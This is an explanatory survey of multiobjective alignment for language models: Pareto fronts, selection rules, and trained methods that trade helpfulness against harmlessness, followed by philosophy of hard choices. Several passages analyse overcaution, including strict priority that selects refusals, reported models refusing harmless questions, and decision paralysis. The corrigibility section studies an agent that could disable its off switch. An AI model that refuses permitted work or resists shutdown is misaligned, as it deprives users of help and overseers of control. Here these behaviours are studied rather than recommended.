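*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states a convexity condition that rules out unsupported outputs. If the attainable loss vectors, together with every vector worse than at least one of them, form a convex region, then every undominated solution minimizes some weighted sum of the losses. A finite set of outputs meets this condition only if one output is at least as good as all the others on every loss, so the theorem is little help with best-of-N sampling.

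*A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) notes that unsupported solutions can even be the majority in optimisation problems with several objectives and whole-number variables. Sampling answers from a language model is very different, so the share of unsupported outputs could be much smaller or larger.

Changing the units of the objectives wouldn't let B win, because multiplying a score by a constant has the same effect as multiplying its weight. Scoring harmlessness out of 100 instead of 10, for example, would only move the weights at which the winner changes. Ceyhan (2026) points out in *ParetoChat* that weights are hard to interpret partly because the scales and units of the objectives affect the result.

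Uneven rescaling, however, can let a weighted sum select B. If a developer replaced each harmlessness score with its square root, A, B and C would have about 1.41, 2.24 and 3. B would then lie just above the segment from A to C and would win for w between about 0.203 and 0.215. The square root keeps the answers in the same order on harmlessness, so it doesn't change which answers dominate which. Whether an answer is supported therefore depends on the spacing of the scores, not just their order. This matters if the developer trusts a reward model to rank answers but not to measure how much better one is than another.

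### The frontier of policies

Training adjusts a policy, which assigns a probability to each output. Researchers usually judge a policy by its expected scores, which are averages over its outputs. For example, Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, define dominance between policies the same way as dominance between outputs, but they compare expected scores instead of the scores of individual outputs. This produces a frontier of policies that differs from the frontier of outputs.

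A policy that answers the cleaning-products question with A half the time and C half the time has expected scores of (6, 5.5). It dominates a policy that always gives B, which has expected scores of (6, 5). But half of the mixed policy's answers are harmful, while B passes the threshold.

More generally, a policy that gives A with probability p and C otherwise has expected scores of (3 + 6p, 9 − 7p), which can be any point on the segment between A and C. Mixtures of all five answers fill their convex hull, and the frontier of policies is the hull's upper-right edge, which runs from E to C to A. No policy on this frontier gives B, because replacing B with an even mixture of A and C keeps expected helpfulness the same and raises expected harmlessness. A policy can dominate the one that always gives B only if it sometimes gives A, because no other answer has a helpfulness above 6.

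Since the convex hull has no dents, every policy on this frontier maximises some weighted sum. Lee and colleagues note that this holds when the available policies include all mixtures of one another, which they call an idealisation for any single model. Even then, the weights don't determine the mixture. At w = 7/13, A, C and every mixture of them tie, and at almost any other weight a single answer has the highest sum.

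In practice, the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the original model, does produce a definite mixture. In the standard formula, given by Lee and colleagues, the ideal policy assigns each output a probability proportional to its probability under the original model times exp(s/β), where s is the weighted sum and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give each of the five answers, w is 7/13 and β is 1. The trained policy then gives A and C 29% of the time each, B 23%, and D and E 9% each. It does give B, but 38% of its answers fail the threshold.

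Expected harmlessness can therefore meet a safety threshold even when many individual answers are harmful. The even mixture of A and C has an expected harmlessness of 5.5, but half of its answers are harmful. Training for the highest expected helpfulness, while requiring an expected harmlessness of at least 5, would be even worse. The optimal policy under that rule would give A four times in seven, for expected scores of about (6.43, 5), so most of its answers would be harmful.

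If the scores measure the value of each answer correctly, a higher average is better for something like computing cost, where a company pays the total and a cheap answer makes up for an expensive one. A safety threshold rules out such offsetting, but an average lets C's 9 make up for A's 2, even though one person getting C does not protect another who gets A. The threshold should apply to each answer, and the number to report is the share of answers that fail it. If the share that passes became a third score, the policy that always gives B would have (6, 5, 1) and the even mixture would have (6, 5.5, 0.5), so neither would dominate the other.

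Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) observe in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* that randomising also makes behaviour harder to reproduce and debug, and that people often dislike it in medicine. They therefore compute the frontier for policies that use no randomness and little or no memory. Whether a policy is undominated depends on which other policies the developer is willing to use. In one of their examples, an agent has two places to reach, and a policy with neither randomness nor memory can reach both with probability 0.7. No other policy of this simple kind dominates it, but an agent that remembers whether it has been somewhere before can reach one place with certainty and the other with probability 0.8.

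Ruling out randomness also makes the frontier harder to compute. For a fixed number of objectives, an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether some policy achieves given expected scores. Delgrange and colleagues prove that for policies with neither randomness nor memory, the same problem is NP-complete even with two objectives.

### Approximating the frontier with language models

People weigh helpfulness and harmlessness differently, so several methods are designed to offer a range of policies along the frontier. The direct approach is to train a separate model for each set of weights, so every new set requires another training run. Lee and colleagues did this for 11 sets of weights with a seven-billion-parameter model, which took about 102 GPU hours.

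Merging needs only one trained model per objective. In a method called Rewarded Soups, developers train one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness from the same starting point, then average their parameters:

θ(w) = w θ_helpful + (1 − w) θ_harmless

If one model gives A and the other gives C, the merged model might give something like B, or something worse than either, whereas choosing one of the two models at random for each answer would give A or C. The averaging step doesn't check where the result lies relative to the frontier. Bone Soups, a variant, trains its models on unequal mixtures of the objectives before merging them. Another method mixes the models' probabilities for each next word, which requires running all of them at every step.

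A weight-conditioned policy is a single model that takes the weights as part of its input. Lee and colleagues put them at the start of the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, the method draws a set of weights, samples an answer, and rewards it with the corresponding weighted sum. The user can then change the trade-off without retraining. But in the cleaning-products example, a user who can set w above 7/13 can ask for A.

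Other methods don't ask the user for weights. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to infer them from the prompt. To get training targets, it scores human-preferred answers with every reward model and converts each answer's scores into weights with a softmax, which gives higher scores larger weights. These weights are fragile because comparisons don't fix a reward model's zero point. If an answer scores 1 on both objectives, each gets a weight of 0.5, but adding 2 to every harmlessness score would raise the weight on harmlessness to 0.88 (with the softmax temperature set to 1). A developer would first have to put the reward models on a common scale. Even with better weights, the method would still use a weighted sum, so it couldn't select B. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) avoids weights altogether by maximising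 one objective and setting minimum levels for the others.

### Two recent comparisons

Researchers often compare these methods by hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of score vectors dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. For the five answers, with (0, 0) as the reference point, the region has an area of 48. Removing B would reduce the area by only 5, to 43, because D dominates part of the same region. Unsupported outputs such as B therefore add to the hypervolume.

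Lee and colleagues compared five methods on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful prompts, using Llama-2-7B as the base model. Their own method, MAESTRO, trains a weight-conditioned policy and concentrates the training on the weights where the policy currently performs worst. They measured average helpfulness and harmlessness at 11 settings of the weights and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

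| Method | How it handles the weights | Mean hypervolume | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | in the prompt | 10.59 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | merges models | 9.48 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | merges models | 8.79 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | inside the network | 7.72 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | target scores in the prompt | 6.60 | 20.12 |

MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups is several times the variation between seeds, so chance probably doesn't explain it. The weights also changed the answers in the expected direction. When asked which animals people can hunt for fun, the model listed animals when all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice about laws and licences when the weights were equal, and refused when all the weight was on harmlessness.

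On a second dataset, models told to favour harmlessness refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, but one that Lee and colleagues had kept out of training penalised them. Part of the frontier measured on that dataset was therefore an artefact of the training reward model. On BeaverTails, where refusing is often right, MAESTRO stayed ahead under the held-out reward models.

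Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, looked at how much the scores vary around their averages. They found that an earlier weight-conditioned method, MO-ODPO, gave answers with widely varying scores at the same weights, and that the scores at different weights overlapped. Their method, MI-EPO, adds a training term that makes answers given under different weights easier to tell apart. They trained Alpaca-7B on 8,000 examples labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness and tested it on 2,000 more. MI-EPO had a hypervolume of 2.70, compared with 1.54 for MO-ODPO and 1.19 for Rewarded Soups. (These figures are not comparable with those of Lee and colleagues, whose scores and reference point differ.)

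The two papers report different results for MO-ODPO. It was the strongest competing method in Xie and colleagues' tests, but when Lee and colleagues reimplemented it, its scores barely changed with the weights. Lee and colleagues attribute this to their own setup, since the original work used a larger model and trained it for longer. Both teams were also testing their own methods. They used models of seven or eight billion parameters, so the rankings may not hold for larger systems.

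Xie and colleagues measure the variation at each setting of the weights with the determinant of the covariance matrix of the scores, which MI-EPO cut from 0.62 to 0.29. The determinant captures more than averages do, but it can miss the variation that matters most for safety. For two objectives, it equals the product of the variances minus the square of the covariance. When a policy gives A half the time and C half the time, the variances are 9 and 12.25 and the covariance is −10.5, so the determinant is 110.25 − 110.25 = 0. A policy that always gives B also has a determinant of 0, so on this prompt the measure would not distinguish a policy that is harmful half the time from one that is never harmful.

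## Rules for picking one undominated output

No weighted sum selects B from the five cleaning-products answers, but several other rules do. Some of these rules use only each output's rank on each objective. Others compare helpfulness scores directly with harmlessness scores, which makes sense only if the two share a scale.

| Rule | Picks the output with | Choice among A to E |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, then helpfulness | the highest helpfulness among outputs with harmlessness ≥ t | B at t = 5, C at t = 8 |
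| Strict priority | the highest harmlessness, with helpfulness breaking ties | E |
| Best worst score | the highest minᵢ rᵢ(x) | B |
| Ideal point | the lowest maxᵢ (zᵢ − rᵢ(x)) | B |

Here t is the safety threshold and z is the ideal point, which combines the best score on each objective. For the five answers, z is (9, 10).

### A threshold, then the most helpful

At a harmlessness threshold of 5, B, C and E pass, and the rule picks B because it is the most helpful of them. At 8, only C and E pass, so the rule picks C. As a developer raises the threshold from 0 to 10, the choice moves from A to B to C to E, so every undominated answer is chosen at some threshold. This holds for any candidate set with two objectives. An undominated output x is chosen when the threshold equals x's own harmlessness, because a more helpful output that passed would dominate x.

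The rule uses only the order of the helpfulness scores. For harmlessness, the developer must also know which score separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. *Safe RLHF* uses its harmful-or-not labels to set this threshold, and *ProSocialAlign* (2025) describes how the cost model learns from a loss that combines those labels with the pairwise comparisons.

If the only samples were A and D, neither would pass, and the system would need a fallback such as drawing more samples or sending a standard refusal. A threshold can also let a tiny score difference decide the outcome. An answer at (9, 4.9) loses to B because it misses the harmlessness threshold by 0.1, which may be less than the reward model's error.

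### Strict priority for harmlessness

Under strict priority, also called a lexicographic order, output x ranks above output y if x is more harmless, or if they are equally harmless and x is more helpful. E wins with a harmlessness of 10. The rule needs only the order of the scores on each objective. It never returns a dominated output, because any output that dominated the winner would rank above it.

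Its weakness is that helpfulness counts only when harmlessness scores tie, and reward model scores almost never tie exactly. An answer at (9, 9.9) would still lose to E. Rounding harmlessness to whole points would create ties and let that answer win, but the developer would then be deciding that differences of less than a point don't matter.

### The best worst score

The worst scores of outputs A to E are 2, 5, 3, 4 and 0, so the rule picks B. The rule's main attraction is that a high score on one objective can't make up for a low score on the other.

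But the rule treats an unhelpful answer as just as bad as a harmful one. If the model had produced only A and E, it would choose A, because A's harmlessness of 2 is higher than E's helpfulness of 0. The rule also ranks D second, ahead of C, although D is dominated and C isn't. This doesn't matter when the system sends only the top answer, but training often uses the lower ranks too.

### The ideal point

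The ideal-point rule measures how far each output falls short of the best score on each objective and picks the output whose largest shortfall is smallest.

| Output | Shortfall in helpfulness | Shortfall in harmlessness | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 9 | 0 | 9 |

A developer can weight the shortfalls, which makes it possible to select outputs that no weighted sum would select. *The Multi-Objective Polynomial Optimization* (2021) shows that for any output that no candidate beats on all objectives at once, some choice of weights can select it. The proof uses weights that make the output's weighted shortfalls equal. For B, weights of 5 on helpfulness and 3 on harmlessness make both weighted shortfalls 15. An output with a lower maximum weighted shortfall would have to beat B on both objectives, and none does.

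The rule can also find outputs that a weighted sum misses. Suppose a developer has tried various weights and found only A and C. *Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information* uses two such outputs to set a local ideal point, which here would be (9, 9). B's largest shortfall from that point is 4, the smallest of any output, so the rule picks B as the compromise.

Unlike the other rules, this one can change its choice when a losing candidate is removed. Without A, the ideal point drops to (6, 10). B's largest shortfall is still 5, but C's falls to 3, so C wins. A developer therefore gets C by removing unsafe answers before computing the ideal point, and B by removing them afterwards. Fixing the reference point at the top of the scale, (10, 10), avoids this and gives B either way.

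### Rescaling one objective

Dominance is unaffected if a developer multiplies every harmlessness score by 10 or adds 5 to each. Two of the four rules are affected:

| Rule | Original scores | Harmlessness × 10 | Harmlessness + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 5, moved with the scores | B | B | B |
| Strict priority | E | E | E |
| Best worst score | B | A | A |
| Ideal point | B | E | B |

Multiplying harmlessness by 10 makes the best-worst-score rule pick A and the ideal-point rule favor E. A's harmlessness becomes 20, so its worst score is now its helpfulness of 9, the highest worst score of any output. Under the ideal-point rule, shortfalls in harmlessness also grow tenfold, so every output except E, which has no shortfall, gets a large penalty.

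The last column is more worrying because comparisons don't fix a reward model's zero point. Two reward models could fit the same comparisons equally well, yet the best-worst-score rule could pick B with one and the most harmful answer with the other. The threshold rule is safe only if the threshold is adjusted along with the scores. A developer who left it at 5 would get A in both rescaled columns.

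The usual remedy is to put the objectives on a common scale. *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (2023) mentions scaling each to run from 0 to 1, and *Divide and Conquer* (2024) divides by the distance between the ideal point and the nadir, which is made up of the worst score on each objective found on the frontier. For the five answers, the nadir is (0, 2). Scaling the scores to run from 0 at the nadir to 1 at the ideal puts B at about (0.67, 0.38) and C at about (0.33, 0.88). Both rules then pick B. They always agree on this scale because an output's largest shortfall from 1 is 1 minus its lowest score.

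Normalising puts both objectives on a scale from 0 to 1, but moving from 0 to 1 may not matter equally on both. It also makes the scale depend on which outputs were sampled. Without A, B would have the lowest harmlessness on the frontier, so its normalised harmlessness would be 0 and both rules would switch to C.

### Ties that let a dominated output win

Three of the rules can return a dominated output when scores tie. *Divide and Conquer* gives the example of (1, 2) and (1, 1), which have the same worst score although the first dominates the second. Similarly, an answer at (5, 5) would tie with B under the best-worst-score and ideal-point rules. An answer at (6, 7) would tie with B under the threshold rule, although it dominates B. A sole winner is always undominated, since any output that dominated it would do at least as well under the rule. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective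 Optimization* (2024) proves the same for a smoothed version of the ideal-point rule.

The simplest fix is to break ties with a second criterion. The threshold rule can use harmlessness, and the other two can use the sum of the scores. A dominating output always has a higher sum than the output it dominates, so it is chosen when the two tie.

Another repair adds a small multiple ρ of the total shortfall to the largest shortfall. *Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information* credits this idea to Steuer and Choo in 1983. B then scores 5 + 8ρ and an answer at (5, 5) scores 5 + 9ρ, so B wins. But C scores 6 + 7ρ, which is lower than B's score once ρ exceeds 1. With a large ρ, the rule behaves like a weighted sum and again fails to pick B. *Approximate solutions to the multiple-choice knapsack problem by multiobjectivization and Chebyshev scalarization* (2023) gives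 a limit on ρ for a version that adds the total before applying the weights. Below that limit, the outputs that win under some positive weights are exactly the undominated ones. For A, B, C and E, the limit is 0.5. It comes from comparing C and E, because E leads by one point of harmlessness while C's total score is two points higher.

### MINT: training on the weaker score

*MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses the best-worst-score rule to choose training data for dialogue models. For each turn, the model writes eight candidate replies. A second language model gives each reply two scores from 0 to 1, one for progress with the task and one for emotional quality. The reply with the highest worst score becomes the preferred one in a training pair, and the reply with the lowest worst score becomes the rejected one. Ties go to the reply with the higher sum of scores, and the method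 drops pairs whose worst scores differ by less than 0.25. The model then trains on the remaining pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

Tu and colleagues place this rule at one end of a family of averages, the power means:

M_p(a, b) = ((aᵖ + bᵖ)/2)^(1/p)

The power mean is the ordinary average at p = 1 and approaches the lower of the two scores as p falls towards minus infinity. Among the five answers, p = 2 picks E, p = 1 picks C, and the geometric mean (the limit at p = 0) picks B. The geometric mean is useful here because multiplying one objective by a constant doesn't change its ranking. Adding a constant can change it. For example, adding 5 to harmlessness makes it pick A.

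The first experiment used emotional support conversations. On 406 turns from 30 held-out conversations, the average worst score was 0.64 for MINT and 0.37 for the supervised model it started from. Both objectives improved, and the average gap between them narrowed from 0.26 to 0.16. The second experiment used price negotiations and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, with no supervised stage. The average worst score rose from 0.583 to 0.657 on 103 turns.

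MINT's gains depended on how unbalanced the starting model was. In full simulated support conversations, MINT stayed ahead of the supervised model, whose replies became less and less empathetic. It also led the original model at first, when that model was warm but offered little practical help, but this lead was gone by the fifth turn. In negotiations, MINT's lead in worst score was 0.077 on the first turn but averaged only 0.001 over eight turns, because the original model was already fairly balanced.

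The same Llama-3.1-8B judge chose the training pairs and scored the results, so some of the improvement may reflect that judge's scoring biases. The main comparisons are with the starting models and human replies, not with the same procedure using summed scores, so they show that training on selected pairs helped but not how much of the improvement came from using the worst score.

Neither experiment measured harm, although Tu and colleagues use helpfulness and harmlessness to illustrate the method. Given outputs A to E, MINT would train the model towards B and away from E, which seems right. But if the samples were the refusal E and an unsafe answer at (9, 3), their worst scores would be 0 and 0.3 on MINT's scale. The pair would pass the filter, and MINT would train the model to prefer the unsafe answer.

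### Self-Priority Alignment

Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, build training pairs with strict priority instead. Their method, Self-Priority Alignment, appeared at the AI conference AAAI 2026 and needs no human labels. The model samples several answers to a prompt, scores them for harmlessness and helpfulness, and writes an improved answer after seeing the samples and their scores. In each training pair, the preferred answer is the more harmless one, or the more helpful one if harmlessness ties. (For some prompts, honesty takes the place of harmlessness.)

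The priority order matters less in practice because the method keeps a prompt's answers only if the improved answer beats every sample on both scores. Dominance alone would therefore give the same result for every pair that includes the improved answer, and strict priority decides only some of the pairs among the other samples. This filter rejects any prompt where one sample is a refusal with the maximum harmlessness score, because no answer can beat that score.

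Second, the training loss gives more weight to pairs whose total scores differ more. The pair A and E (totals 11 and 10) would get less weight than B and D (11 and 9), even though A and E are eight points apart on harmlessness. When one answer is much safer and the other much more helpful, the differences cancel in the totals, so the loss can give the least weight to pairs where the priority order matters most.

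Huang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with GPT-4o as the main judge. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related prompts, Llama's harmlessness rose from 9.62 to 9.90 out of 10 and its helpfulness from 5.23 to 7.14. Results on WildGuard, a harder dataset, were more mixed:

| Llama-3.1-8B tested on WildGuard | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.22 | 6.09 |
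| SPA trained on WildGuard | 8.85 | 6.22 |
| SPA trained on PKU-SafeRLHF | 9.29 | 5.26 |
| Trained on WildGuard to imitate the preferred answers | 9.79 | 3.20 |

The last row is what one would expect if the model had drifted towards refusing. But imitation had little effect on Mistral, so the result may be specific to Llama.

Huang and colleagues also compared SPA with Self-Criticism, another method in which a model improves its own answers. SPA was more harmless (9.90 to 9.65) but less helpful (7.14 to 7.68). SPA led on their combined score when harmlessness was weighted 5, 10 or 20 times as heavily as helpfulness. Self-Criticism would lead at any ratio below about 2.2, so the ranking depends on the method's assumption that harmlessness takes priority.

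### Priority orders and the off switch

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies a priority order to corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent has five objectives, in descending priority: defer to people, keep the off switch usable, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. In the simplest case, a one-round game, the agent can disable the switch and act at once, wait for a person's approval, or shut itself down.

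Nayebi calls the order lexicographic but builds it as a weighted sum, U = α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅. A weighted sum can reproduce strict priority if the scores are bounded and can't differ by arbitrarily small amounts. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the harmlessness weight only has to be more than ten times the helpfulness weight, because one point of harmlessness then outweighs all ten points of helpfulness. If harmlessness scores could differ by as little as 0.01, the harmlessness weight would have to be more than 1,000 times the helpfulness weight.

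Nayebi's conditions have the same logic. If the task score lies between −M and M, the weights must decrease from α₁ to α₅ and satisfy

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Mα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Mα₅
- α₄ > (2M/|c|)α₅

In the last condition, c is a penalty for irreversible effects, between −1 and 0. To rule out all such effects, |c| has to be the smallest penalty that any of them can incur. If that penalty were 0.01 and M were 1, the weight on avoiding irreversible effects would have to be more than 200 times the weight on the task.

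Under these conditions, Nayebi proves that an optimal agent always waits for approval when it can, keeps the switch working, makes only true statements, avoids irreversible effects, and does the task as well as it can within those limits. The proof is possible partly because the four safety objectives don't conflict in this game. Waiting and telling the truth together get the top score on all four, so no other choice can dominate that one on safety, and the priority order only has to stop the task from outweighing it. The result would be less reassuring in a setting where telling the truth made an irreversible effect more likely.

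A second theorem covers agents that learn the objectives imperfectly. The chance of failure is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)(ε_plan + 4ε_model)

where the Δs measure how comfortably the weights meet the three conditions, ε_plan is the loss from imperfect planning, and ε_model is the largest error in the learned total U over every possible history of the game. As an illustration, let M be 1, |c| be 0.5 and the weights be 60, 31, 30, 20 and 1. If each learned objective could be wrong by up to 0.001 and planning were perfect, the bound would be about 10%. Raising the safety weights further has limited value because they also multiply the errors in the safety scores. And since the bound depends on the largest error anywhere, a low average error on test data wouldn't establish it.

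### Strict priority and refusal

The argument for strict priority is that no gain in helpfulness should justify a loss of safety. Huang and colleagues argue that when a question concerns self-harm, medicine or law, even a small loss of harmlessness can be ethically unacceptable. A fixed weight allows such a loss whenever the gain in helpfulness is large enough. Strict priority also prevents an error in the helpfulness score from making the system prefer a more harmful answer.

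The objection to strict priority is that it favours refusal. Choosing E over C gains one point of harmlessness and loses all of the helpfulness. A refusal can score near the top on harmlessness for almost any prompt, so strict priority could select one even when the user asks for a soup recipe. Refusing can also cause harm that the score doesn't measure, since someone who can't find out which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may mix them.

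More objectives make the problem worse. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (2021), describe a "decision paralysis" under both strict priority and the rule of choosing the best worst score: every action scores negatively on some objective, so doing nothing wins. If each action had an independent 10% chance of a negative score on each of 20 objectives, only about 12% of actions would have no negative scores.

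Capping harmlessness at a threshold before applying strict priority addresses much of this objection. With a cap of 5, B, C and E all count as 5 on harmlessness, so the system picks B, the most helpful of the three. No gain in helpfulness can compensate for falling below 5, but harmlessness above 5 earns no extra credit. Huang and colleagues define their goal as meeting a safety threshold before improving helpfulness, although their training pairs use the uncapped order. If every candidate falls below the cap, the rule still picks the most harmless one, so the system also needs a final safety check.

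A written specification can make the same distinction without numbers. One reproduced in *SIGMA* (2026) puts safety and ethics above helpfulness when they genuinely conflict, and forbids violating certain hard constraints whatever the benefit. These constraints apply only when harm is reasonably likely. The specification also discourages refusing ordinary requests, on the grounds that "unhelpfulness carries real costs".

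Above the threshold, the capped rule lets any gain in helpfulness justify any loss of harmlessness, so B, with a harmlessness score of 5, beats C, with 9. If the difference between 5 and 9 represents real danger, the threshold is too low, and raising it to 8 would select C. For an assistant that answers ordinary questions, the capped rule still seems a better starting point than strict priority, which would choose the refusal however safe the alternatives were.

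Smith and colleagues object that designers may not know where to put a threshold, and suggest a gradual penalty instead. Their main proposal is to replace each score x with ln(x + 1) if x is positive and 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise, then add the results. If harmlessness is measured from the threshold of 5, A's harmlessness becomes −3 and contributes about −19, far more than its helpfulness can offset. C wins with a total of about 3.0, followed by B with 1.9. The rule still depends on the choice of zero point and units.

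They compared this method with a thresholded priority rule from earlier work by Vamplew and colleagues in four small grid worlds, multiplying one reward at a time by factors from 0.01 to 100. All the methods eventually learned the tasks about equally well, so the differences in their results reflect mistakes made during training. The gradual method did at least as well as the threshold method when the task reward was rescaled, but neither was reliable when the safety penalty was rescaled. In a world where the agent must push a box without trapping it against a wall, cutting the safety penalty to a tenth lowered the threshold method's average score from 10.9 to −15.2 and the gradual method's from 11.1 to −14.4.

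### Showing a person several outputs

A system can also show a person a short list of outputs and let them choose. The person sees everything on the list, so the developer should remove unsafe outputs first. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (Boehmer and Wittmann, 2026) compares three ways to choose k outputs from a frontier. All three use the differences between scores, so they too need a common scale.

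- Uniformity makes the two most similar outputs on the list as different as possible. It measures distance by adding the differences on each objective.
- Coverage makes sure that every output on the frontier is close to one on the list, by minimising the largest distance to the nearest listed output.
- Directed coverage, which Boehmer and Wittmann introduce, replaces that distance with the amount by which the missing output a beats the listed output s, Σᵢ max(aᵢ − sᵢ, 0).

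Suppose the system shows two of the three safe undominated answers, B, C and E. Uniformity picks B and E, which are 11 points apart. Coverage allows either B and C or B and E, because in both cases the omitted answer is 4 points from the nearest one shown. Directed coverage picks B and C because E beats C by only one point, while C beats E by three, so the user loses less when E, the refusal, is left out. Without the safety filter, uniformity would show A and E, the same pair that crowding distance keeps.

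Boehmer and Wittmann test the methods against five axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement | Uniformity | Coverage | Directed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | improving a listed output doesn't remove it | no | no | yes |
| ε-split proofness | replacing an output with two near-copies doesn't put both on the list | yes | no | no |
| Extremism monotonicity | a listed output with the highest or lowest score on an objective stays if that score becomes more extreme | yes | no | no |
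| Standout consistency | the list includes any output whose smallest lead over another exceeds every lead that others have over it | no | no | yes |
| Outlier consistency | a list of two or more includes any output farther from all the others than they are from one another | no | yes | no |

Uniformity and coverage fail monotonicity because improving an answer can bring its scores closer to those of another answer, which makes it seem redundant. This is a serious flaw when the list is meant to help someone choose. Split proofness also matters, since samples from one model are often near-copies. Extremism monotonicity is less attractive when one objective is safety, because it would keep the most harmful listed answer on the list even if that answer became more harmful.

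With three or more objectives, finding the best list is NP-hard for all three methods, but 16 samples give only 560 possible lists of three, so a program can check them all. In experiments on 19 benchmark problems, lists chosen by uniformity or coverage were typically more than 50% worse on directed coverage than the best possible list. So the choice of method matters, but the benchmarks used test functions and simulated agents rather than language model answers, and no people chose from the lists.

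## Choosing between outputs that cannot be compared

Each rule in the last section picks an undominated output, but that doesn't show that the outputs it rejects are worse. Of the answers about cleaning products, B at (6, 5), C at (3, 9) and the refusal E at (0, 10) are undominated and pass the safety threshold. The threshold rule picks B and strict priority picks E. Whether either choice is a mistake depends on why dominance doesn't rank these outputs. The developer may not know the right weights, or there may be no right weights.

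### The small-improvement test

One option can be obviously better than another even when their scores are incomparable. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates, since only one includes cake, but nobody finds the choice hard. Wang calls two options incommensurable when neither is better overall and they are not equally good. Incommensurability is a matter of overall judgement, so a pair of score vectors can't establish it.

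Philosophers usually test for incommensurability by slightly improving one option. Suppose a developer has studied B and C and prefers neither. The developer can check whether they are equally good by raising B's helpfulness from 6 to 6.1 and changing nothing else. If B and C were equally good, the improved B would be better than C. If the developer still has no preference, B and C were not equally good.

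No weighted sum with positive weights can reproduce that judgement. With a weight of 4/7 on helpfulness, B and C tie at 5.57, and the improved B scores higher, at 5.63. At any other weight, either B or C was ahead before the improvement.

However, a developer who doesn't know the right weight can get the same result. Suppose the developer believes the right weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6. C beats B at weights below about 0.571, and the improvement only lowers that boundary to about 0.563, so the developer still can't tell which is better. So the test shows only that the developer doesn't judge the two equal, not that no right weight exists. The improvement must also be big enough to notice, and a reward model's error may exceed 0.1.

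Wang argues that two options can really lack a ranking, using Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who must either join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother. Wang thinks the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute and how much his mother would suffer. A minority of philosophers, the epistemicists, hold that such choices are always hard because of ignorance. The story doesn't refute them, because someone who knows every consequence might still not know how much each one matters.

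A third reading is vagueness. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) treats uncertainty about what makes an AI system safe as a problem of vagueness that arises in design, training and deployment. On this reading, "safe enough" has no precise boundary, so where the threshold is set at 5, 4.8 might have served as well.

The reading affects what a developer should do next. If the gap comes from not knowing how often readers of B go on to mix the chemicals, the developer can try to find out. If nobody can name a finding that would show whether B or C is better, more data is unlikely to help, and someone has to choose between them.

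### Sen's case for stopping at a maximal option

Amartya Sen argues that reasoning can properly end without a best option. In his example (Sen 2016, in *Reason and Justice*), a man named Ashraf can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After reasoning as far as he can, Ashraf may conclude that neither rescue is at least as good as the other. He has still answered every question about the pair, since "saving Nineveh is at least as good" and "saving the people is at least as good" are both false. He can also rank other pairs. For example, he would give up Nineveh to save all of Syria. Both rescues are maximal, meaning that no available option is better than either, so he can reasonably choose either one, but not an option worse than both.

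Sen argues that people can make reasoned choices without a complete ranking, so the objection that a complete ranking would make decisions easier begs the question. He also distinguishes an incomplete ranking from the lack of a common unit. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them without a common unit.

Sen calls a gap in a ranking "assertive" if it is a conclusion of the reasoning, and "tentative" if more information or thought might close it. His example of a tentative gap is Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't work out which was better. One probably was, but either was better than starving. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen calls the underlying problem "decisional inescapability", meaning that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. An assistant is always in this position, because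 sending nothing also has consequences for the user. Sen's advice is therefore useful even to a developer who can't tell whether a gap is tentative or assertive.

The advice applies to a ranking that includes everything that matters. A is maximal on the two scores alone, but a developer who also applies the safety threshold ranks B above A, so A is not maximal for them.

Jitendranath (2024), in *Optimization and Beyond*, objects that Sen's rule eliminates hard choices, which he defines as choices with no rationally justified option. His example is Sophie, a prisoner whom a Nazi guard forces to choose which of her two children will live. Both options are maximal, so on Sen's view she has a justified choice and the case isn't hard. Jitendranath finds this counterintuitive.

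He also gives a formal argument. It assumes that if choosing from a set isn't hard, and choosing between a new option y and anything one would pick from the set isn't hard either, then adding y to the set doesn't make the choice hard. Every pair of options contains a maximal one, so Sen's rule makes every pair easy to choose from. Adding options one at a time extends this to every finite set. For a partial order the argument is shorter, because every finite set has a maximal element.

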